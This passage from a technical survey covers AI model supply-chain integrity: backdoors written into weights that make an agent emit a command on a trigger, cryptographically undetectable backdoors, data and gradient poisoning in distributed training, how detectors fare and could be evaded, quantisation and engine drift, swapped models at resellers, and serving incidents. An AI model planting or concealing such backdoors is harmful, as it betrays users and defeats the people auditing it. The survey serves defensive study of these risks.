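A score of z = 5 gives an activation of about 24.8, and z = −5 gives 0.17. Doubling the input weights changes the scores to 10 and −10, and the activations to 100 and 0.005. Larger weights therefore make the neuron respond more strongly to the trigger and less to everything else.

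A refined version of the attack adjusts the same few neurons by training. It made an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model predict the full command in 98.6% to 100% of triggered cases, but results on two larger models were less consistent. None of the models produced the command without the trigger. The researchers measured these results on recorded transcripts and did not let compromised agents act freely. Of 88 computer tasks, a clean model completed 41 and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that could be due to chance.

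*Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the method. Attackers would need write access to the stored weights, for example through a compromised account or one of the routes into training software.

### A backdoor that no test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. They showed that such a backdoor can be planted in any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) if testers can only query the model. This result assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security already does.

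The attacker adds to the classifier a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer. The attacker has the secret key, so they can produce a valid signature by making small changes to an input. Nobody else can do so with a realistic amount of computing, so testers will not find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. Someone who can read the model's code or weights might still notice the added check.

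A stronger result covers testers who have the weights and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models, those whose hidden layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and tampers only with these numbers. The proof for one such method, random Fourier features, assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. A similar proof for random networks of simple neurons relies on the difficulty of another problem, sparse principal component analysis.

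This stronger proof doesn't cover today's language models, because they learn their hidden layers. It also doesn't rule out checking how a model was made. If the developer has to use random numbers chosen by someone else, and an auditor can replay the training exactly, the attacker has nothing left to tamper with.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, backdoors that come only from poisoned data can't have this kind of cryptographic protection. The attacker's examples must teach the model a rule for recognising triggers it has not seen. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so any rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to teach. In experiments with language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded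 when the rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The theorem helps only a defender who already has examples of triggers and wants to work out the rule behind them, so it is no use for discovering that a backdoor exists. It also assumes that the attacker influences training only through the labels on the examples. An attacker could instead edit the weights, and Kaneko cites work from 2024 in which researchers wrote a cryptographic backdoor directly into a model's weights.

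### What detectors catch

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus edits as detectable by leading AI agents. The Lazarus researchers tested this on 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints. They gave two AI models up to two hours with each checkpoint, without the original weights or any hint about the trigger. They also fitted a simple statistical detector to five features of the weights and tested it on 35 edited and 31 clean checkpoints.

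The last column of the table shows how many alarms would be correct if one checkpoint in 1,000 were edited.

| Detector | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Statistical detector | 91.4% | 9.7% | 1% |

These detectors are good enough to pick out checkpoints for closer inspection, but an alarm alone would usually be false. A clean verdict is not much better evidence. Opus 5.5 called 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints clean. GPT-6 Astra never called a checkpoint clean, and gave no decision on 102 of the 103 clean checkpoints. The clean samples are also small, so Astra's 1% false-alarm rate is based on a single mistake.

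All the edited checkpoints came from three base models and one family of attacks. An attacker who knew the detectors could try to avoid the features they measure, and poisoned training data may not leave the same pattern in a few neurons. Another Microsoft method looks for poisoning more directly, by checking for memorised training data and unusual patterns in the attention layers, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*. It does not need to know the trigger in advance, but a secret loyalty has no trigger for it to find.

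Comparing a model with its original weights is more reliable than examining it alone. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, whereas a Lazarus edit makes large changes to a few neurons. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. This comparison assumes that the base model is clean. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data, both models contain it, and the comparison may show only ordinary fine-tuning.

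## Training spread over many machines and organisations

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs working on one shared set of weights. ByteDance used 12,288 GPUs for a 175-billion-parameter model, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The GPUs combine their results every few seconds, so an error on one machine soon spreads to all the others. Some developers also train across machines that belong to strangers, and nearly all depend on other companies for data, labels, computing power or a model to start from.

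### How thousands of chips train one model

The basic method is data parallelism. As *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) explains, each GPU or group of GPUs holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of the data. The GPUs then average their gradients and apply the same update to every copy, which keeps the copies identical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a run like Meta's Llama training repeats this cycle about every 6.2 seconds.

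A single copy of a large model doesn't fit on one GPU. The weights of Llama 3 405B fill about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, roughly ten times the memory of the GPUs that trained it. Developers therefore divide each copy as well, usually in several ways at once:

- By layers. One group of GPUs calculates the first ten layers, say, and passes its results to the group that holds the next ten.
- By matrices. To calculate 1 × 5 + 2 × 7, one GPU works out the 5, another works out the 14, and they add the two.
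- By experts. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Different GPUs hold different experts.

The copies normally average their gradients with an operation called all-reduce. In the common version that *LoCo* (2024) describes, the GPUs form a ring and pass running totals around it. Each GPU adds its own numbers, and all of them receive the final result. This is fast, but a GPU mostly receives totals, not other GPUs' individual gradients, so it can't easily detect an incorrect gradient. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each GPU instead collects the separate gradients for its share of the weights and adds them up itself. DeepSeek chose this to reduce rounding errors, but it would also make the gradients easier to compare.

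### One wrong gradient among four

Suppose four workers (machines that each hold a copy of the single-weight model) start training from a weight of 0.5. Their examples differ slightly, so they calculate gradients of −8, −7, −9 and −8. The average is −8, and with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight becomes 0.9.

If the fourth worker sends 40 instead of −8, the average becomes 4 and the weight becomes 0.3. All four copies make this update, so comparing them does not reveal the wrong value.

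Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single bad worker can make the average anything it likes. To produce an average of U among n workers, it sends

n × U − (sum of the other gradients)

which here is 4 × 4 − (−24) = 40. The same is true of any weighted average that gives every worker some weight.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of unusual gradients. Three such rules would handle the four workers' gradients as follows.

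| Rule | How it works | Result | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Takes the middle value, or halfway between the middle two | −7.5 | 0.875 |
| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest | −7.5 | 0.875 |
| Krum | Chooses the one gradient that is closest to its nearest neighbours | −8 | 0.9 |

Krum gives each worker a score, the sum of the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where f is the number of bad workers it should tolerate. With n = 4 and f = 1, it counts one neighbour. The honest workers each score 1 and the bad one scores 47², or 2,209. The honest workers tie for the lowest score, so Krum chooses the lowest-numbered worker among them.

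The median works because, as long as most workers are honest, it can't fall outside the range of honest values. Krum's proof requires more than 2f + 2 workers to tolerate f bad ones, so tolerating one takes at least five workers, though Krum can still help with four. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested a backdoor attack in a system with four workers. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time with averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean (which are the same for four workers) and 6.4% with Krum.

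### Small changes that pass as honest

These rules guard against gradients that stand out. But honest gradients also vary, because each worker has different data, and attackers can send values within that range. Suppose three honest workers send −9, −8 and −7, and two attackers both send −7.1. The median is then −7.1 instead of −8, so the attackers have chosen the result without sending anything unusual. They can push it in the same direction at every training step.

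*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) used this idea to attack real networks. The colluding workers use their own data to estimate the average and spread of the honest values for each weight, then all send a value slightly to one side of the average. If 24 of 50 workers collude, the paper recommends a shift of 1.75 standard deviations, intended to leave at least two honest workers further out so that the attackers' value becomes the median. The paper treats this outcome as likely, but under its own assumptions it happens only about 28% of the time for any one weight. The attack doesn't depend on it, because the median otherwise still falls among the honest values furthest to that side.

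In one experiment, 12 of 51 workers tried to plant a backdoor in a small image classifier, triggered by a bright square in the corner of the picture. Without an attack, the classifier's accuracy was 59.6%.

| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Pictures with the trigger that got the attackers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
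| Bulyan (Krum, then trimmed mean) | 51.9% | 84.3% |

All three defences did far worse than plain averaging, which diluted the attackers' small changes with those of the 39 honest workers. Krum did worst because it uses only one worker's values and often chose an attacker's. Averaging is not safe either, because the backdoor worked every time against it when the changes were larger and the task was easier.

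Later aggregation rules are better. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents one with a proven limit on how far attackers can shift the result. The rule stopped many existing attacks with little loss of accuracy.

Even so, *Adaptive Consensus Gradients Aggregation for Scaled Distributed Training* (2024) says that averaging and similar sums are still the most common methods. Large laboratories have reasons to keep using them. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) points out that robust methods often send redundant data or pass every update through a trusted server, which is impractical for models with billions of parameters. Krum also compares every pair of workers. With 128 copies of Llama 3 405B, that would mean 8,128 comparisons of 405 billion numbers each, every few seconds.

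Robust aggregation would also protect a laboratory less than it would a group of strangers. All the machines in the laboratory's cluster run the same software, so an attacker who corrupts a shared library controls every worker, and no aggregation rule can help when most workers are compromised. Robust aggregation would help more against a single defective chip, but a laboratory can also look for defective chips by repeating calculations.

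### When other machines write the training examples

Reinforcement learning divides the work again, between machines that produce the answers (the generator) and machines that update the weights (the trainer). The two run different software because generating text quickly and calculating gradients need different optimisations. As a result, rounding leads them to compute slightly different probabilities for each token.

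*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a model with 8 billion parameters. After the words "The problem states", the generator's most probable next token was "that", while the trainer's was a colon and line breaks.

This matters because the usual update rule assumes that the answers came from the trainer's own probabilities. If a token has a probability of 2% in the trainer and 1% in the generator, it turns up half as often as the rule assumes. The trainer can correct for this by multiplying the token's contribution by

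k = trainer's probability / generator's probability

which is 2 in this case.

To measure the harm, the researchers built VeXact, a generator that matches the trainer bit for bit, and compared it with vLLM, a widely used program. They trained a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters on mathematics problems once with each, keeping everything else the same. The average reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with vLLM, but reached 0.753 with VeXact. On separate competition problems, the final score was 0.067 with vLLM and 0.534 with VeXact.

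The reward can also fall without a comparable jump in the loss, as it did in one run of a smaller model with vLLM, where it dropped from about 0.9 to 0.4. This happens partly because an improvement in the trainer may not carry over to the generator. In the first ten steps of another test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction after an update, while with VeXact none did. These experiments show that rounding alone can ruin a run whose data, rewards and code are all correct, although they cover mainly mathematics and models far smaller than the leading ones.

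Mixture-of-experts models are affected most, because a tiny difference in the router's calculation can send a token to a different expert. Developers have three main remedies.

**Reweighting.** Multiplying by k is correct on average, but a few enormous values of k can dominate an update. Developers therefore usually cap it. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that a fixed cap treats tokens unevenly. If p is the trainer's probability and d is the trainer's odds divided by the generator's, then

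k = p + (1 − p) × d

When d is 2, k is only 1.01 for a token with p = 0.99, but 1.9 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap on k therefore mostly affects tokens the model is unsure of. On all three models tested, capping d instead gave the best average accuracy of the methods compared.

*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch between the training and inference programs to the common number format bfloat16. FP16 also uses 16 bits but is more precise. The next number after 1 is about 1.001 in FP16 and 1.0078 in bfloat16. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch about 24 times smaller. The researchers tested this on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve 20% to 80% of the time, so sound training should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. With uncorrected bfloat16 training, accuracy peaked at 73% or 84%, depending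 on the software, and then collapsed. The only reweighting method that remained stable reached 95%, and FP16 reached 99%. However, FP16 can't represent numbers above about 65,000, which could cause trouble in extremely large models.

DeepSeek designed the kernels for DeepSeek-V4 to give the same bits in pretraining, later training and inference, and reports little loss of speed. *Detent* (2026) lists four other projects that have made generator and trainer bit-identical. For assurance, an exact match is the best remedy, because the trainer can recalculate the generator's probabilities and any difference then points to a fault, the wrong weights or tampering. It also avoids a problem that Qi and colleagues point out with reweighting, which still tunes the weights for the trainer's arithmetic even though users will get answers from software like the generator's.

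### Training among strangers

Machines in different data centres, or in people's homes, can't exchange full gradients every few seconds over ordinary internet connections. Instead, each participant trains alone for many steps and then shares the total change in its weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such pretraining run up to that time. Each participant had at least eight data-centre GPUs and trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, which took about 70 seconds each. To save bandwidth, participants sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, in a compact format, which reduced the data to less than 1/146 of its full size.

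A few months later, *Agora* (2026) reported a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, trained in 40 days mostly on consumer GPUs. Prime Intellect had run earlier projects of this kind, as had Nous Research on its Psyche network.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | Approved participants, up to 14 machines at once |
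| Consilience (Psyche) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | Anyone with the hardware; at least 70 took part |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion tokens | Anyone; 330 machines took part |

Covenant-72B does about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so these models are years behind the leading ones.

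Approving participants establishes who they are, not whether their work is right. In an early volunteer run that *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes, the organisers kept a list of approved participants and simply assumed that every gradient was correct. Covenant-72B let anyone join, so it had to check the work:

1. A program called the validator measures the model's error on a little text, applies one participant's change and measures the error again. It does this for only some participants in each round.
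2. It compares the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. If the change helps more on the other text, the participant gets a negative score, since they may have copied someone else's work.
3. It combines these results with past scores and simpler checks, and selects up to 20 participants for the round.
4. Before averaging, the system scales each change relative to the median size, so that nobody can dominate as the fourth worker did by sending 40.

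These checks are good at catching laziness and crude sabotage, but a backdoor could pass them. In the two-weight model, the second weight, v, matters only when a trigger is present. Suppose an attacker's submission improves the first weight as an honest one would and also adds 0.1 to v. The validator's text doesn't contain the trigger, so the submission scores as well as an honest one. Averaging over 20 participants reduces the addition to 0.005 per round, but the other participants' submissions don't reverse it. If the validator selected the attacker every time, v would reach 7 after 1,400 rounds, about a quarter of a run as long as Covenant-72B's. A real network is more complicated, but its validator could miss a backdoor for the same reason. Replaying a submission exactly, as auditors can with OPEN-1B, would expose the addition, but each replay would take another 20 minutes on the same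 hardware.

Participants also have to trust the organisers. Covenant-72B's organisers prepared and hosted the training text, changed the learning rate during the run and did the final fine-tuning themselves, offline. The validator's scores don't cover any of these steps. No single party held Pluralis-8B's complete weights, which makes the model harder to steal but also prevents a participant from testing it alone.

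### Who can vouch for what

A model trained in one company's data centre also depends on outsiders. Each sees only part of the process, so each can honestly sign a statement only about that part.

| Organisation | What it can see | What it can sign for | What it cannot vouch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor or web crawler | Its sources and its own cleaning | The files it delivered, and when | What the developer kept, or whether a source was poisoned |
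| Labelling firm | The examples, the instructions and its staff's answers | Which instructions its staff followed, and how it settled disagreements | What the labels taught the model |
| Base-model supplier | Its own data, settings and tests | The weights it released, and its account of how it made them | What later fine-tuning did to them |
| Cloud provider | The machines, their firmware and when jobs ran | Which hardware and firmware it supplied | Whether the customer's code or data was right |
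| Developer | Its own code, rewards, fine-tuning data and tests | The stages it carried out | Anything its suppliers did not disclose |

Even if all five statements are true, changes can go unchecked where work passes from one organisation to another. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a vendor may change how it cleans its data without giving notice or a new version number, and the developer's next dataset will differ as a result. The mix of documents may also shift if someone changes how the developer's own import software retries failed downloads, even though the sources and the training code stay the same. Neither organisation has checked that the files the vendor delivered are the ones the developer trained on, though both can truthfully say they did their part.

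Contracts can assign responsibility for such gaps, but they don't provide evidence. The developer needs to record what it receives from a vendor when it receives it, because it can't reconstruct the old data from the vendor's current version.

### The images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of about five billion images with captions. Developers had used it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus report that many other generators derived from it, and that nobody could list them all.

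The images made up about one in five million entries, so a reviewer checking entries at random would have had to view 15 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Once researchers had found the images, the dataset's publisher could remove them, but this didn't change the models already trained on them. Developers would have had to identify those models, then withdraw or retrain them.

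Users of ordinary software can partly address this problem by searching their lists of dependencies when a library turns out to be dangerous. A model file need not contain such a list. People had fine-tuned the generators, merged them with others and published the results, often without contact with the people who chose the original data. A merged model has several parents, and its weights don't reliably reveal any of them.

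Gaps in the records compound, because one missing link hides every model further down the chain. If nine out of ten developers record what they built on, a search from the dataset will find 90% of the models trained directly on it, but only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of those four steps away.

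## How the deployed system can differ from the model that was tested

Even a checkpoint with complete records is only part of the system people use. Testers usually examine it under one set of conditions. The operator then compresses it, converts it to run on particular chips and adds other software around it. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that each of these steps can change how the service behaves, even though the model's name stays the same.

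| Step | What it does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Stores the weights with fewer digits | Accuracy, especially where two answers are nearly tied |
| Compilation | Translates the model for a particular chip | Rounding, and anything a compiler bug affects |
| Batching and routing | Groups requests and sends them to servers | Rounding, and which version or settings a user gets |
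| Decoding settings | Control how the software picks each token | Randomness, repetition and length |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions | Tone, refusals and subject matter |
| Filters | Block or rewrite requests and answers | What reaches the user |
| Retrieval | Adds documents from a search index | The facts an answer relies on |
| Tools | Let the model call other programs | The actions it can take |

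These parts also depend on one another in ways that no file records. For example, a retrieval index works properly only with the embedding model (the model that turns text into numbers for searching) that was used to build it. If the operator updates the embedding model but forgets to rebuild the index, the search returns less relevant documents without raising an error.

### Rounding the weights

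Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to four shrinks Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 70 gigabytes to about 17.5. One simple four-bit method stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 and multiplies it by a scale shared by a block of weights. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.91, −0.38, 0.12 and 0.05.

1. The largest weight is 0.91, so the scale is 0.91 / 7 = 0.13.
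2. Dividing the weights by the scale gives 7, −2.92, 0.92 and 0.38.
3. The file stores the nearest whole numbers: 7, −3, 1 and 0.
4. When the model runs, the software multiplies them by 0.13 and gets 0.91, −0.39, 0.13 and 0.

If all four inputs are 1, their weighted sum falls from 0.70 to 0.65, which would change the model's choice if another token scored 0.68. The smallest weight has become 0, so its input no longer has any effect. A single very large weight does more damage. If the first weight were 9.1, the scale would be 1.3 and the other three weights would all become 0.

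Quantisation can also activate behaviour that is absent at full precision, so testers have to test the quantised model itself.

Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, compared 19 endpoints (addresses at which providers offer a model) for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Six used 8-bit arithmetic or carried labels such as "Turbo". These six scored an average of 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit endpoints on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. There was no gap on simple general-knowledge tests.

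The size of the effect is uncertain. AIME has only 30 questions, and the paper gives the largest gap between endpoints as 9.5 points in one place and 12.5 in another. OpenAI originally released most of this model's weights in a 4-bit format, so the loss probably comes from the rest of the calculation or from other settings.

### The same weights in different software

An inference engine is the program that runs a trained model. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five models on five engines and a reference program, with the same prompts, precision and hardware. Each program always picked the most probable token and handled one request at a time. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference program but 61.9% on Ollama, a popular engine for personal computers.

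Two hidden defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama added a start-of-text token to the prompt even when told to leave the prompt alone, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also penalised tokens that had already appeared, which is a handicap in calculations that reuse the same numbers. Switching off the penalty raised the score by 11.7 points.

Both faults are easy to correct once someone knows about them. Differences in rounding are harder to remove because they come from the methods that make engines fast. These differences shifted some scores by several points, in no consistent direction. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, within a single engine, changing only the code for the attention layers altered the text of 39% to 55% of answers. Most altered answers are presumably no worse, but safety results can change too. In Pape and colleagues' tests, the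 success rate of attempts to persuade the DeepSeek model to break its safety rules varied by 8.9 points between engines.

A reader of a test report therefore needs to know which engine the testers used. Pape and colleagues found 2,257 recent papers that ran language models locally and released no code, and only 36% of them named the engine.

### One open model, many providers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model Kimi K2, began checking other providers of the model after users complained about its tool calls. A tool call is a request to another program, which rejects it if the format is wrong. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and compares the responses with those of Moonshot's own service. The table gives some of the results for one version of the model in November 2025. The agreement score is high if a provider's copy calls tools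 on the same requests as Moonshot's copy.

| Provider | Agreement on when to call a tool | Tool calls | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | (reference) | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Together | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service matched only about 84% of the time because the model picks tokens partly at random, so Moonshot accepts any match rate above 80%.

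The standard open-source engines vLLM and SGLang also produced valid calls only 76% and 73% of the time, so these results don't show that any provider cheated. Moonshot's advice to providers suggests why. Its own service renames the labels of earlier tool calls before the model sees them, and Moonshot recommends software that forces each call into the right format. So some of the reliability that Moonshot's customers associate with Kimi K2 comes from code around the model, which people who download the weights don't get. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* also recommends newer versions of the model's chat template, the file that arranges a conversation into a single text.

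In April 2026 Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks. The company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores users had reported to wrong decoding settings, but also describes widespread differences between Moonshot's own service and other providers'. One of the new checks uses long mathematical answers because short ones can hide the effects of quantisation and memory bugs. The full set takes about 15 hours to run on two servers with eight GPUs each.

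### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

A provider might also serve a cheaper model under an expensive one's name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, investigated "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in countries where the official service is unavailable. They used LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a library of known models, and Model Equality Testing, which checks whether the answers could plausibly come from the same distribution as the official model's. To measure the tests' error rates, they also ran them on their own endpoints, where they knew which model was answering.

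| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Swapped models missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3% | 5% |
| Model Equality Testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At three resellers, 11 of 24 endpoints failed the LLMmap test. A 3% error rate would produce, on average, less than one false alarm among 24 endpoints, so many of the 11 had something wrong with them. Four of the 11 matched a larger or newer model than the customer had asked for, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. A reseller trying to save money is unlikely to make that substitution, so some of these failures may be routing mistakes or errors in the test.

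Matching the official model's fingerprint doesn't guarantee that a resold model will perform as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint at all three resellers, yet its score on medical exam questions fell from 84% on the official service to about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues can't tell from the outside what caused the drop.

Other researchers look for any change but don't try to identify the new model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which some providers disclose. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked providers about earlier cases, one of them, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly but would not discuss details. The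 method can't distinguish new weights from new software. In laboratory tests, given one altered and one unaltered copy of a model, it gave the altered copy the higher score for change about 92% of the time.

Only about a quarter of endpoints disclose these probabilities. A later method, from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the answers. It uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied. If the first token's score is higher by d, the software picks it over the second with probability

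1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

where T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. With an exact tie, the probability is 50%. Suppose an update raises d to 0.01. At T = 1 the probability becomes 50.25%, which is almost impossible to notice. At T = 0.001 it becomes 99.995%, so a few samples can reveal the change. But three samples from a tied prompt will all be the same a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed, so the method combines five prompts. It ranked altered copies above unaltered ones about 90% of the time.

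Over 23 days, 8 of 53 commercial endpoints changed. Together AI's public changelog confirms one case, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many parameters. A program that used the old name would have kept receiving answers, but from the new model.

A dishonest provider can make a substitute model harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that recognise test questions and answer them with the correct model, or that use the substitute for only some requests. If only a tenth of answers come from the substitute, the average difference from the correct model is a tenth as large, and a tester needs roughly 100 times as many samples to detect it.

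### What a fixed version number covers

Silent changes became a public controversy in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4% between March and June. They had tested the model only on primes, and critics objected that a model could produce this result merely by switching its usual answer from "prime" to "not prime". A revised test that also included numbers that aren't prime found a smaller drop, from 84% to 51%, the figures Cesarano and Monperrus cite.

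The study also compared two versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. This makes it good evidence that an update can make a model worse at something, but not that OpenAI secretly changed a fixed version.

Providers now typically offer version-pinned endpoints, whose names often include a date and are meant to keep referring to the same model. OpenAI's pinned endpoints appear to have been stable. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 19 of its endpoints for a combined 6.9 years and detected no changes. By the 3/n rule, the true rate of detectable changes is probably below one every two years per endpoint. A customer still can't keep using a pinned model after the provider retires it, and a pinned name doesn't guarantee that the software and hardware running the model will stay the same.

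### Three bugs in one month

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three bugs made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025, while the models' names stayed the same.

| Start (2025) | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | The router sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for extremely long inputs | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 |
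| 25 August | A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code |
| 26 August | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes disappeared from consideration |

The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The router tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people were affected much more than others.

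The third bug was linked to a problem Anthropic noticed in December 2024, when its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The compiler had converted some steps from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, so different parts of the calculation identified different tokens as the most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second fault. The software used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers turned on debugging tools.

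Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and partly because the scores were too noisy. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

The variety of hardware slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and each bug caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but at 0.18% on Amazon's. Users' reports therefore seemed to contradict each other, and no single cause explained them all. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working servers from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live service.

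### Changes to the prompt

An operator can change a system prompt in seconds, without changing the model. xAI's chatbot Grok had three such incidents on the social network X in 2025. In February someone instructed it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. In July it posted antisemitic messages. According to Chauvin and colleagues, xAI and one of its founders blamed the first two incidents on employees acting without permission and the third on a faulty update.

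After the May incident, xAI started publishing Grok's prompts and promised stricter review of changes. Outsiders can now examine the intended prompt, but they can't tell from the published version which prompt the servers are using at a given moment.

A prompt is the easiest part of the system to read, but its effects can still be hard to predict. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had found no problem. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test for two models, and Anthropic removed the line after four days.

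Two other changes had already made Claude Code worse that spring. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of tests. None of the three changes affected developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface, so tests of that interface would have missed them all.

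### Why ordinary monitoring misses these changes

Operators of online services usually monitor crashes, error messages and delays. A model with a faulty prompt still returns valid text without delay. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of an operator who rebuilds the search index, tightens a filter and edits the system prompt within two weeks. The answers get worse, but every dashboard looks normal. By the time enough users have complained, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

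Cesarano and Monperrus propose tagging each response with the checkpoint, prompt, search index, filter settings and decoding settings used to produce it. The operator would also track features of the responses, such as length and refusal rate, and compare any shift with the record of changes. They say that mainstream serving software does neither.

Tagging each response with its server settings lets the operator compare responses from different configurations. Suppose 5% of answers are normally poor, but 0.8% of requests go to a misconfigured server where 25% are poor. The overall share of poor answers rises only from 5% to 5.16%, which is easy to mistake for chance. With the tags, the operator can compare 25% with 5% directly.

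The operator still has to identify the poor answers and choose the right things to record. Cesarano and Monperrus's list leaves out the chip, the compiler and the batch size, which mattered most for Anthropic's third bug. Pape and colleagues recommend that providers send customers a system fingerprint with each response. This is a short code that changes whenever the underlying software or model changes. It would help customers of an honest provider, but a dishonest provider could swap the model and keep sending the old code.

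## Signed records and hardware attestation

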